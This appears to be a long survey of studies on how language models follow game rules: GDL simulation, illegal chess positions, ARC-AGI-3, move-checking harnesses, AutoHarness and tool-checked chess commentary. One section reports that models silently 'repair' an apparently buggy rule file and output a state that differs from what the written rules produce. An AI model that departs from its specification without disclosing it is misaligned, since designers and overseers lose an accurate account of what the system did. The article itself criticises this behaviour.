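Exact matching is a strict standard for lists of legal moves, because a chess position often has thirty or so and one omission makes the answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the complete list in only 15% of chess positions, but its lists overlapped with the correct ones by 78% on average (the number of moves in both lists divided by the number in either). It gave the exact next state in 85% of chess positions, so it was much better at carrying out a move than at finding every legal move.

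The names in the rule file also affected accuracy. When Świechowski and colleagues repeated the five-move task with every name replaced, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings and to 52.3% with unrelated words, such as "openvessel" for a cell. The larger drop with unrelated words suggests that the model partly relies on what a word usually means even when the file defines it. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild. That is fair for the two Gemini models with random strings, but GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 38.9% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the type of name.

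### Diagonal moves, white squares and brackets

In the game *battlebrushes*, players may move in four directions, but models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. The rule for legal moves refers to the condition `adjacent`, which other rules define elsewhere in the file, and Świechowski and colleagues suspect that models lose track of such chains of definitions. Across all the games, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in games whose rules for the next state were more deeply nested (a correlation of −0.53). The name `adjacent` may also mislead models, since in everyday English a diagonal neighbor is adjacent.

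The study reports that its two strongest models wrongly included these diagonal moves both when listing legal actions and when choosing their own moves. But both Gemini models scored 100% at listing the legal actions of *battlebrushes*, so their diagonal moves must have come from the longer task, in which a model picks five moves in a row and works out the final state. A model can apparently apply a rule perfectly when asked what it allows, yet break it during a different task.

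Models also fail to drop facts that should lapse. In two small versions of checkers, the initial state lists both the white and the black squares, but pieces use only the black squares, and the rules copy only those into the next state. Models kept the white squares in the list after the first move, when they should have removed them.

The effect on the scores is large. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right every time in both games when given a state and one move, but never exactly right when it had to make one move from the initial state. Its answers in the second case overlapped with the correct ones by 51% and 53%. A model that kept all the white squares but did everything else correctly would score about the same, because the extra facts nearly double the list. Across all 35 games, Gemini's accuracy on a single move was 95.6% from a given state and 86.3% from the start. These two games account for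 more than half of the difference.

Some apparent rule errors are only punctuation errors. Formatting, rather than false beliefs about the game, probably explains most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures in *battlebrushes*, where it was right in 30% of trials after five given moves. Its average overlap was also exactly 30%, so every imperfect answer scored zero. An answer with a few wrong facts would have earned partial credit, whereas one that the parser could not read earned nothing. Świechowski and colleagues attribute the low score to complex interactions that amplify early mistakes, but they mention elsewhere that the model kept misplacing brackets in this game although it had identified the relevant facts. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 100% on the same task.

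### Silent repairs

The rule file for *farmers*, a trading game, seems to contain a mistake. Świechowski and colleagues noticed that it lacks two rules that common sense would lead a reader to expect, about what happens to a player's other goods when the player buys or grows something new. The study doesn't make clear whether the file fails to remove the old goods or fails to carry them over. The second is the easier mistake to make in a language where facts lapse unless a rule carries them forward. The models computed the next state as if the missing rules were there. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the file contained mistakes, it pointed out the missing rules.

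Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 95% of the *farmers* trials after one move from the start, 55% after two and 30% after five. This decline would fit a gap that matters only once a player already owns something, although ordinary errors also accumulate over five moves.

Whether the repair is an error depends on which rules belong to the reference world. If the rule file defines the game, the model's answer contains false claims about the next state. If the designer's intention defines it, the model is right and the simulator is wrong. But the evidence for that intention is thin, consisting of the researchers' common sense and the answer of a model they had asked to look for mistakes.

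The model's answer is harder to defend than a chess arbiter's decision by analogy. FIDE advises arbiters to use analogy where the Laws of Chess give no answer, so an arbiter who does this is not making up rules. A GDL file always gives an answer, because whatever the rules cannot derive is false. In *farmers* that answer is odd but definite, and the model replaced it with a different one, even though the prompt asked for the exact state.

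The practical case against silent repairs seems even stronger. The program that runs the game will follow the file as written, so the model's version of the state will drift from the real one. A designer who uses the model to test the rules will not learn of the bug, and two models may repair the same file differently. The most useful reply would give the state that the written rules produce and add that a rule appears to be missing. The study's instructions ruled this out by requiring models to omit all comments, so they were partly responsible for the silence. The study therefore leaves open how often a model that was free to comment would mention the missing rule.

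The white squares in checkers are a similar case. On a real board they do not disappear when somebody moves, and a player would never notice the difference. The diagonal moves cannot be excused this way, because they break the game under its written rules and any plausible reading of the designer's intent.

### GPT-4 as a game engine

Rules in ordinary language leave much more to common sense. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to replace the program that runs a text game. The 31 small games they used were about everyday science, with tasks such as washing dishes or mixing paint. GPT-4 received the rules in English, an action, and the current state as a structured list of objects and their properties, and had to produce the next state.

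Wang and colleagues separated the direct effect of an action from the changes that follow in the environment. If a player turns on a sink, the direct effect is that the sink is on, and a cup in the sink then fills with water. On transitions where something changes, GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects and 49.7% of the environment's changes correctly. When it had to predict both in one step, its best result was 59.9%. At that rate, they point out, a simulation would have less than a 1% chance of still being correct after ten steps. Most errors involved values that require arithmetic, such as temperatures, or practical knowledge, such as camera settings.

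Removing the rules from the prompt lowered the one-step result only from 59.9% to 54.1%, so GPT-4 apparently got most of its correct answers from what it already knew about sinks and paint. The rules mattered more for predicting the environment's changes, but their effect depended on who wrote them. When GPT-4 had to list only what changed, it got 49.7% right with rules it had written from the game's code, 22.2% with rules by a human expert, and 22.3% with no rules. Wang and colleagues report no obvious difference between human and generated rules, which is true of most of their results but not of this one.

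Four of the paper's authors also attempted the task and scored 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. The test used the five games where GPT-4 had done worst, with transitions chosen so that it failed on about half. The result shows that humans can do the task, but the size of the gap means little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6% in the later General Game Playing study, compared with GPT-4's 59.9%, and Świechowski and colleagues describe their results as a substantial improvement on the earlier literature. Part of the difference must come from the task. A GDL file contains everything needed to compute the next state, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge, such as how plumbing works. Leading models of 2026 still missed about a quarter of *HalluWorld*'s causal questions in gridworlds, so high accuracy on one type of game does not carry over to all others.

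### Chess positions that cannot occur

The tests so far gave the model a valid state and asked what follows from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead gave models 500 chess positions that break the rules and asked for an evaluation. The prompt listed defects to check for first, including two kings of one color, pawns on the first or eighth rank, and impossible castling rights. If models found any violation, they had to return an empty value and describe the problem. All 500 positions fail the validity check of python-chess, a widely used programming library.

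| Model | Refused to evaluate | Gave an evaluation | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | 17.8% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 55.8% | 0% |

One position has a white pawn on g1, which is impossible because white pawns start on the second rank and only move forward. DeepSeek Chat gave White a 100% chance of winning. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also gave numerical evaluations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused and cited the pawn as the reason. The chess engine Stockfish produced a number too, so an evaluation from a strong engine doesn't prove that a position is legal.

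Some defects are much more serious than others. A program generated the positions from six patterns, but 90 of the positions lack the intended violation. Nearly all of those 90 fail the check only because of another defect, usually a castling right or an *en passant* square that the pieces do not allow. A model that overlooks a stray castling right and evaluates the rest of the board makes a repair much like the one in *farmers*. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure, which is reasonable given how explicit the prompt was, but it is much less serious than evaluating a board without a black king.

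Subtle defects do not account for all of the weakest models' errors. The patterns with subtler defects contain 148 positions. Even if DeepSeek Chat evaluated all of them, at least 131 of its 279 evaluations were of boards with two white kings, no black king, a white pawn on the first rank, or ranks 2 to 7 full of pawns. The corresponding minimum for Grok 4.1 Fast is 74.

A model could also score well on this test by refusing too readily, and another part of the study shows that models do reject legal positions. Hu and colleagues rotated 500 positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which leaves them legal. Across the six models, 1,367 of 3,000 requests about the rotated boards produced empty answers, compared with 355 for the same boards before rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 cases, the model declared the position illegal or impossible, most often on the grounds that one side had more than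 one king. Every rotated board has exactly one king of each color. The models applied the rule about kings to pieces that were not there, so these are state errors that look like rule errors.

On more ordinary positions, the models differ in how often they refuse needlessly, which the table does not show. In a test with 500 pairs of legal positions, GPT-5.1 left at least one position unevaluated in 18 pairs and Grok 4.1 Fast in 137. Grok therefore made more errors of both kinds, accepting many impossible boards and rejecting many possible ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best at refusing illegal positions, was the only one of the six models, all from 2025, that reasoned before answering. Hu and colleagues note that a filter on the provider's side could also explain some of the differences.

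### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 handmade, turn-based puzzle games. The player receives no written rules or instructions and has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning by trying actions. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with them.

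When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, draws on 160 recorded runs to explain the models' scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually noticed what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it. They also applied rules from games they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout* and wasted actions testing mechanics it did not have. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that pieces moved in mirror image, but on the next level it began inventing rules about punching holes. As with the repairs in *farmers*, the models relied on their expectations about games in general instead of the rules of the game in front of them,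 although here nobody had told them the rules.

A model can even win with a false rule. In a game labeled `ka59`, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but it still won the first level in 37 actions. The second level required the real mechanic, pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept its theory and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly, partly because of changes to the harness. The standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each action, except for any notes the model writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under these conditions. OpenAI then ran it with two changes, keeping the earlier reasoning and summarizing old context instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that these changes tripled the model's score. ARC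 Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup so that models from different companies are comparable. It has since begun to report scores under both conditions, and calls the second one the provider adapter.

The contrast was greater with the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The model found the rules almost every time when it kept its working, but much less often when it had to condense that working into notes, so its failures were at least partly failures to remember what it had learned.

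In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100% for GPT-6.2. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed the adapter to get that score. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

ARC Prize scores actions, and nobody scores the rules that a model writes in its notes, so a model can get a perfect result despite writing some false statements along the way. Still, a run of lucky wins like the one in `ka59` doesn't plausibly explain GPT-6 Astra's results. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and later levels tend to expose a false theory. It also kept precise notes of positions, the lengths of mechanisms and the coordinates of the controls, in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a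 separate setup where it could write and run code, it wrote a small program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what then happened on the screen.

Other developers have built such testing into the harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open-weight Qwen model that tests each guess about the rules with a few actions. It then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. A list of rejected guesses should help stop a model from repeatedly returning to the same ones, as ARC Prize had seen GPT-5.5 do with *Tetris* and *Frogger*. But Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, so the list's contribution is unknown.

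The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, welcomed the explicit models of the game in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and called their robustness the key open question. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The games also show when a prediction is wrong, so a model that has inferred a false rule can try another, whereas the models in the General Game Playing study had one reply and no feedback. Because ARC-AGI-3 has no rulebook, it cannot test whether a model will follow a written rule that seems odd, and a model could score 100% on it and still silently "correct" the rules of *farmers*.

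## Checking actions before they take effect

An action is easier to check than a sentence, because a program only has to find out whether the rules allow it. In the four-piece chess position from the first section, White has twelve legal moves. A chess program can list them all, and any other move is illegal.

A harness is the code around a model that shows it the state, parses its reply and passes the action to the environment. It can check the action against the list of legal moves before the board changes. Studies differ in how the harness handles an illegal move, and this can determine whether a model finishes nearly all of its games or almost none.

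### From a reply to a move

Suppose the harness sends the model the FEN code and asks for a move in UCI notation, which gives the starting square followed by the destination. The model replies with a paragraph about active rooks that ends in `a1a8`. The harness first has to find the move in the paragraph. If it requires an exact format, it will reject some legal moves because of a stray word or a missing bracket. If it accepts anything that looks like a move, it may pick one that the model mentioned but rejected.

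The harness then looks for `a1a8` among the twelve legal moves and doesn't find it, because Black's pawn on a5 blocks the rook. It can declare the game lost, ask the model again, or play a random legal move for it. If it asks again, it can report only that the move was illegal, or also show the board or list the legal moves.

The number of attempts a model gets makes a large difference by itself. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) asked models for a move in each of 1,000 chess positions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, gave a legal move in 71.6% of them when the prompt did not list the legal moves. The table shows how such a model would fare over a 40-move game if each attempt had the same 71.6% chance of being legal.

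| Attempts before the game is lost | Chance of forfeiting on any one move | Chance of getting through 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | under 0.001% |
| Three | 2.3% | 40% |
| Six | 0.05% | 98% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has misread the board may repeat the same illegal move, while a helpful error message may correct its mistake. But the rows describe realistic harness designs, and the model is equally weak at chess in all three.

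The rate of illegal attempts also depends on the unit of counting. If the harness re-prompted this model until it gave a legal move, the model would make 284 illegal attempts per 1,000 replies, but about 397 per 1,000 moves played.

A third measure is the share of lost games that were lost through illegal moves. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the chess competition on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where AI models compete at games. Its illegal moves may have been rare even so. If a single illegal move lost the game, a model that moved legally 98% of the time would still forfeit more than half of its 40-move games.

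### Three commands and two error messages

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models in a harness that makes them request the information they need. On its turn, the model can reply with one of three commands. `get_current_board` returns a drawing of the board, `get_legal_moves` returns the list of legal moves, and `make_move` followed by a move plays that move. A model loses the game if it sends three faulty replies at the same step or goes through ten exchanges without moving. The opponent plays random moves, so the games mainly test whether a model can finish one.

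When a reply contains no recognizable command, the harness returns "Invalid action" and lists the three options again. When the move is illegal, the error message includes the move and the FEN code of the position, but not the reason the move is illegal.

The paper prints two of these messages, which come from different mistakes. In one, the model is playing black and submits `b6c5`, but the piece on b6 is a white knight. This looks like a state error, since the model seems to have treated the piece on b6 as its own. In the other, the model tries to move its pawn diagonally from d5 to e4, which is legal only as a capture, but e4 is empty. The model may have treated e4 as occupied, or it may have misapplied the rule. The harness counts both simply as illegal moves.

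Kolasani and colleagues separate these "wrong moves" from "wrong actions", which are replies in which the harness found no command. Models averaged 75 wrong moves and 123 wrong actions per 1,000 moves. The paper's abstract mentions "hallucinated actions", but a rambling reply with no command may contain no false claim.

The paper concludes that most failures come from models that cannot call the commands correctly, rather than from illegal moves. The counts per 1,000 moves partly support this. The paper also cites its breakdown of abandoned games, which attributes 65% of them to "too many wrong actions". This doesn't support the conclusion, because the paper defines that category to include games that ended because of repeated illegal moves.

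Among the 44 models that scored any points, faulty replies ended 72% of games played by non-reasoning models and 24% of those played by reasoning models. Another 35 models lost all their games this way. Some models that lost games to faulty replies could play reasonable chess. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% against the random player, counting a draw as half a win. When Kolasani and colleagues combined its suggestions with those of a weaker model and had a model from the GPT-4.1 family write the final reply, the score rose to 78.9% and every game ended naturally. GPT-4.1 scored only 43.8% by itself, so the improvement probably came from fixing the format of Gemini's replies rather than from better chess.

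### Taking the list away

Kolasani and colleagues removed the `get_legal_moves` command for two models, both on low reasoning settings. They also replaced the usual drawing of the board with a FEN code, because the drawing doesn't show castling rights. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the result. According to the main text, OpenAI's o4-mini did better without the list of legal moves, scoring 86.7% against 73.3% in the standard harness, but the board format also differed between those conditions. An appendix makes a fairer comparison, using the FEN code in both conditions. There, o4-mini scored 95.0% with the list and 86.7% without it, a difference of 8.3 points, or two and a half wins, since each condition had only 30 games. Grok 3 Mini's score fell much more, from 63.3% to 36.7%.

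Putting the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt had a larger effect on o4-mini than removing that information. With the information in the prompt and `make_move` as the only command, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. In the standard harness, it could request the same information at any time.

*ChessArena* tested the list on more models, putting it in the prompt for most of them and allowing five retries before a forfeit. The table gives results for the 1,000 single positions. A "top move" is one of the three best according to the chess engine Stockfish.

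| Player | Legal, with list | Legal, without list | Top move, with list | Top move, without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.1% | 64.5% | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Random legal moves | 100% | – | 14.8% | – |

The list makes all five models look almost equally good at following the rules, although their legal rates range from 9.8% to 98.0% without it. The three strongest models also found slightly more top moves without the list. These differences are only about three points each and could be chance, but they don't suggest that the list helps a strong model choose well.

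These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably need the list less, since GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on *HalluWorld*'s legal-move questions.

### Legal moves from players who do not understand the game

Given the list of legal moves, Qwen3-8B played legally 96.2% of the time, which only required copying an item from the list. It chose top moves slightly less often than random play would. When Liu, He and colleagues asked it 200 questions about what was on a particular square, it answered 36% correctly, so in most positions it probably could not identify the piece it was moving.

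The same thing happens in full games. Qwen2.5-Max, a much larger model in the *LLM CHESS* tests, never lost a game through faulty replies, but it never won one either. It drew 29 of its 30 games against the random player, usually by moving pieces back and forth until the 100-move limit. In *ChessArena*, the random player has a higher rating than several models that see the list. The July 2026 version also reports that none of its 13 models beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur.

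*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compared two open-weight language models with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from wins and losses. They played *Exploding Kittens*, a card game in which a player who draws the Exploding Kitten loses unless they hold a Defuse card. The models received the same information as the agents, converted to text, along with the legal moves. If a model named an illegal move, the harness played a random legal one instead of asking the model again.

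Gemma-4-31B named an illegal move only 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and Qwen3-30B never did. Both still lost heavily to the trained agents, which beat Gemma 6.5 to 1 and Qwen 8.5 to 1. Qwen won half of its 200 games against an opponent that played at random.

Gemma and Qwen fell short in how they used Attack cards. An Attack makes the opponent take extra turns, each of which risks drawing the Exploding Kitten. If a player who already owes turns plays an Attack, the opponent must take all of those turns plus two more. Ananda Kumar calls this the strongest tempo move in the game. The trained agents used 31.9% of their Attacks this way. Although the prompt stated the rule word for word, Gemma did so with 3.7% of its Attacks and Qwen with 0.6%, less often than random play (5.5% to 6.8%).

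These percentages are shares of all Attacks, and they depend partly on the opponent because a player can make the move only when it owes turns. Gemma made 104 of its 246 such moves in its 200 games against the random player, which attacks often. Its games against the trained agents are a better comparison, because the agents' own 31.9% comes from games against the same opponents. Gemma's share in those games was 2.4%. Opportunities still differ, since two players who both use the move keep giving each other chances to repeat it, but that seems unlikely to explain a thirteenfold gap.

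Ananda Kumar concludes that the models know the rule but rarely use it. The evidence that they rarely use it is strong, but it is less certain that they know it, because a model could choose from the list of legal moves without understanding the rule. Asking the models to predict how many turns the opponent would owe after such an Attack would test this directly. If they answered correctly, their failure would be in planning.

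### When there is no list to consult

Chess has excellent programs that list legal moves, but a new board game may have only a rulebook, in which case someone has to write a program to check moves.

The easiest way to check an action is to have another model review it. Yang, Berthellemy and Topcu (2024) did this in *Reasoning, Memorization, and Fine-Tuning Language Models for Non-Cooperative Games* for Goedendag, an unpublished variant of the board game Stratego. They divided each turn among four copies of GPT-4o-mini. The first summarized the position, the second picked a small area of the board, and the third chose a move within that area. The fourth checked the proposed move against all the rules. It could approve the move, reject it, or reject the whole area because nothing there could move. After a rejection, the copy responsible for the rejected choice chose again.

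With this arrangement, 5.75% of actions broke the rules, compared with 21.0% when a single model chose a move. Picking a small area seems to have helped more than the checking model, because it left fewer moves to get wrong. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that picks an area but kept the checker, the error rate rose to 31.3%, which is worse than the single model with no checker. A model that misreads a rule when it chooses a move can easily misread it again when it checks one. The researchers never tested the system without the checker, so the checker's contribution is unknown.

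The same experiment shows how substituting moves can hide errors if only the win rate is considered. Yang and colleagues replaced illegal actions with random legal ones. Without the area step, the share of illegal actions rose fivefold to roughly three in ten, yet the win rate against a random player fell only from 66% to 63%.

A model can also translate the rulebook into formal logic once, for example into the Game Description Language from the previous section, and an ordinary program can then test every move against the translation. The verdicts are then at least consistent. The program will catch syntax errors in the translation, but not missing rules or well-formed rules that differ from the rulebook. If the model leaves out castling, for example, the program will treat castling as illegal and show no error message.

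### AutoHarness

*AutoHarness*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has a model write the checker as code and correct it by trial and error. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes two Python functions. `propose_action` reads the board as text and returns a move. `is_legal_action` reads the board and a move, and returns true or false. The system then repeats four steps:

1. The code plays ten copies of the game in parallel, for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops when the environment rejects a move or the code crashes.
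2. A component called the critic collects up to five of the failed steps, with their error messages.
3. Gemini rewrites the code. If `is_legal_action` had approved the rejected move, Gemini revises both functions. If `is_legal_action` had correctly called the move illegal, only `propose_action` needs revising.
4. The system scores the code by its share of legal moves and keeps every version in a tree. It picks the next version to improve by Thompson sampling, a method that usually favors the most promising option but sometimes tries others.

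The process ends when every move is legal or time runs out. In actual play, Gemini proposes a move itself and `is_legal_action` checks it. If the function returns false, the harness tells Gemini that the move was illegal and asks for another.

Lou and colleagues applied this to 145 games and variants from TextArena, a collection of text games that includes chess, checkers and Sudoku. They removed the lists of available moves from the prompts so that the code could not copy them. On the 32 games they examined most closely, the process took 14.5 rounds on average. Chess and Othello were among the slowest, taking more than 60 rounds each. In new test runs, the code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

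The checker made a small model competitive with a larger one. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its harness won 56.3% of matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and Pro won 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, the harness raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. Two puzzles, *Peg Jump* and *Rush Hour*, accounted for about two-thirds of that rise. Flash had also made the largest share of illegal moves in those two games, so most of the gain came where a legality check should help most.

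In another experiment, Lou and colleagues let the code play the one-player games by itself. It earned an average reward of 0.870, slightly more than GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting (0.844), and cost almost nothing to run. This shows that Gemini could write workable rules and tactics when it had many chances to correct them. It is little evidence of whether Gemini follows rules during play, because no language model chose any of the moves.

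AutoHarness still needs an environment that rejects illegal moves during training, thousands of times if necessary. These mistakes do little harm in a text game, but trial and error would be a poor way to learn which commands destroy a company's files.

### When the generated checker is wrong

According to the paper's appendix, Gemini 2.5 Flash made illegal moves in seven of the 16 one-player games even with the harness. In the *Fifteen Puzzle*, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, only 96.6% of its moves were legal. These results contradict the abstract, which states that the harness prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games.

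The perfect test scores came from runs in which the code chose the moves. Gemini proposes different moves and reaches different positions, including some that the training runs may never have visited. The function may have approved illegal moves in those positions, or the harness may have given up after too many rejections and allowed an illegal move. The paper does not say which happened. Still, the checker helped a good deal, since Flash's legal-move rate in the *Fifteen Puzzle* was 84.7% without it.

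If `is_legal_action` approves an illegal move in a game, the environment rejects the move, which reveals the mistake. If it rejects a legal move, the mistake is harder to notice because the move never reaches the environment. The revision rules that Lou and colleagues describe cover only moves that turned out to be illegal, and the score measures only the share of moves that were legal, so a checker that is too strict can score 100%.

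This could happen in chess. The function receives only a drawing of the board, which doesn't show castling rights. If it rejects castling in every game, it will never approve an illegal castling move, so training won't correct it, but the player will lose a useful move. A measure of strength such as the win rate might reveal the loss, but only if castling affected the results enough.

False rejections also add false information to the model's input. After a warning that a move was illegal, the model may avoid similar moves for the rest of the turn. In *Lights Out*, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lamps, 100% of Flash's moves were legal without the harness and 99.76% were legal with it. A checker that rejected legal moves could have caused this drop, but with 20 matches per game it may be chance.

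Generated code can also contain rules that the model supplied itself, much like the repairs to *farmers* in the previous section. The program that AutoHarness wrote to play *Minesweeper* assumes that the board has ten mines, with a comment in the code that this is a common setup. The assumption affects only the program's guesses about where the mines are. A similar assumption in a legality test would force the model to obey a rule that was only a guess.

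The remedy for false rejections is to send some rejected moves to the environment anyway and see whether it accepts them. In a text game, this takes a few extra training steps. If the environment accepts a move that the checker rejected, the system has found an error that cannot be seen in its current score.

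## Checking free text against a game engine

A program can check a single move by looking for it in the list of legal moves. A paragraph of commentary is harder to check because one sentence may contain several claims, some about the position before the move and others about positions that may never arise. Something has to turn the text into questions that a program can answer, and in current systems a language model usually does this.

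### From a paragraph to a set of queries

Suppose White captures the pawn on a5 in the four-piece position from the first section, and a model generates this comment: "White wins a pawn that had no defender. The rook now controls the fifth rank, and Black cannot stop it from reaching a8. White's position is a pleasure to play."

The first sentence claims that White captured a pawn and that nothing defended it. The program has to check for defenders on the board before the move, because afterwards White's rook stands on a5. It can check the claim about the fifth rank by listing the squares the rook attacks after the move. For the claim about a8, it has to try each of Black's five legal king moves and confirm that the rook can still reach a8 after every one. No query can decide whether a position is a pleasure to play, so the program should leave that claim out of the score.

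The other four claims are true. The checker then has to combine these verdicts into a score, such as the share of false claims.

### How ACT-Eval works

In *Hallucinations on the Board* (August 2026), Hebbar, Oh and colleagues automated these steps in a system called ACT-Eval. They tested it on 325 pairs of a chess position and a move. Of these, 75 come from a textbook and 50 from annotated games in the 2026 Candidates tournaments. The other 200 come from 100 positions where people are likely to err, each paired once with the best move and once with a likely human mistake. A model receives the position's FEN code and the move, and explains the move to a club player. In one condition, it can query chess tools before writing.

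ACT-Eval then processes the commentary in three stages:

1. GPT-5.4 splits the text into claims and each claim into sub-claims. It rewrites every sub-claim so that it makes sense by itself, including any moves that lead to the position in question.
2. GPT-5.4, now acting as the judge, checks the sub-claims with more than 15 chess tools. It has to call at least one tool before giving a verdict.
3. For the 125 positions with expert annotations, the judge counts how many of the expert's points the commentary also makes.

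| Type of tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Board | The piece on a square, the legal moves, the material on each side |
| Attack and defense | The squares a piece attacks, the attackers and defenders of a square, whether a piece is pinned |
| Lines | Whether two squares share a line, whether a file is open |
| Variations | The position after a sequence of moves |
| Engine | Stockfish's evaluation of a position or move, and its preferred moves |

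One claim in the paper is that Qe4 (moving the queen to e4) centralizes the queen, attacks the bishop on b4, and prepares to infiltrate along the e-file. The judge looks up e4 and finds the queen, which came from b1, so it accepts that the move centralizes the queen. It then requests the squares that the queen attacks from e4. The list doesn't include b4, so the queen doesn't attack the bishop. The judge also rejects the infiltration, because a pawn on e5 blocks the file. Two of the three parts are false, and the claim as a whole counts as incorrect.

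The verdict on b4 is as reliable as a legality check. The verdict on the e-file is more debatable, since a player can prepare to use a file that a pawn still blocks. The judge inferred that the sentence was false from the pawn's position, which the tool had supplied.

ACT-Eval has three main metrics. *Precision* is the share of checkable claims that are correct in every part. *Recall* is the share of the expert's points that the commentary covers. The third is an F1 score for recognizing bad moves, which is high only if the commentary criticizes most of the bad moves and few of the good ones. Hebbar and colleagues also report the share of checkable sub-claims that are false.

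Precision is a strict measure because one wrong sub-claim makes the whole claim wrong. If a claim has three sub-claims, each with an independent 22% chance of being wrong, the whole claim is correct 47% of the time (0.78³). With a 9.2% chance of error per sub-claim, it is correct 75% of the time.

### What the tools improved

| Model | Tools | False sub-claims | Precision | Recall | Bad-move F1 |
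|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 22.0% | 53.9% | 44.6% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 9.2% | 59.4% | 44.0% | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 20.8% | 55.3% | 45.3% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 13.4% | 56.4% | 58.3% | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 10.0% | 74.2% | 58.2% | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 6.7% | 52.0% | 48.2% | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 36.7% | 40.5% | 30.1% | 23.9 |
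| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 14.6% | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 44.1% | 24.7% | 16.0% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 55.5% | 22.0% | 13.9% | 27.6 |

Tools more than halved GPT-5.4's sub-claim error rate, from 22.0% to 9.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well without any tools, at 10.0%.

Precision improved much less, rising by 5.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. If errors were independent, GPT-5.4's figures would imply about two and a half sub-claims per claim without tools and more than five with them. Perhaps models with engine access write longer variations, so each claim has more parts that could be wrong. The scoring rule may also contribute, because it requires every part of a claim to be verifiably correct. Taken literally, this means a whole claim would fail if it had one part that no tool could decide.

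Gemini's measured precision falls with tools because it used up its ten rounds of tool calls on 29.8% of the positions and wrote nothing, and each blank counts as zero. Excluding the blanks, its precision with tools would be about 74%, the same as without tools.

The best systems covered only about 58% of the experts' points. Choosing the best commentary for each position raises recall to 83.1%, so different models tend to miss different points. The judge was also stricter than people, crediting an average of 33% of the expert points on a sample of 25 commentaries, while two human annotators credited between 41% and 47%.

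The largest gain was in recognizing bad moves. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 of 265 moves and was right about five, which is no better than random guessing. With tools, it criticized all 41 bad moves and two that were not bad. Stockfish supplied both the tool output and the correct labels, so the result mainly shows that a model can report an engine's evaluation.

### Why errors remain when the writer has an engine

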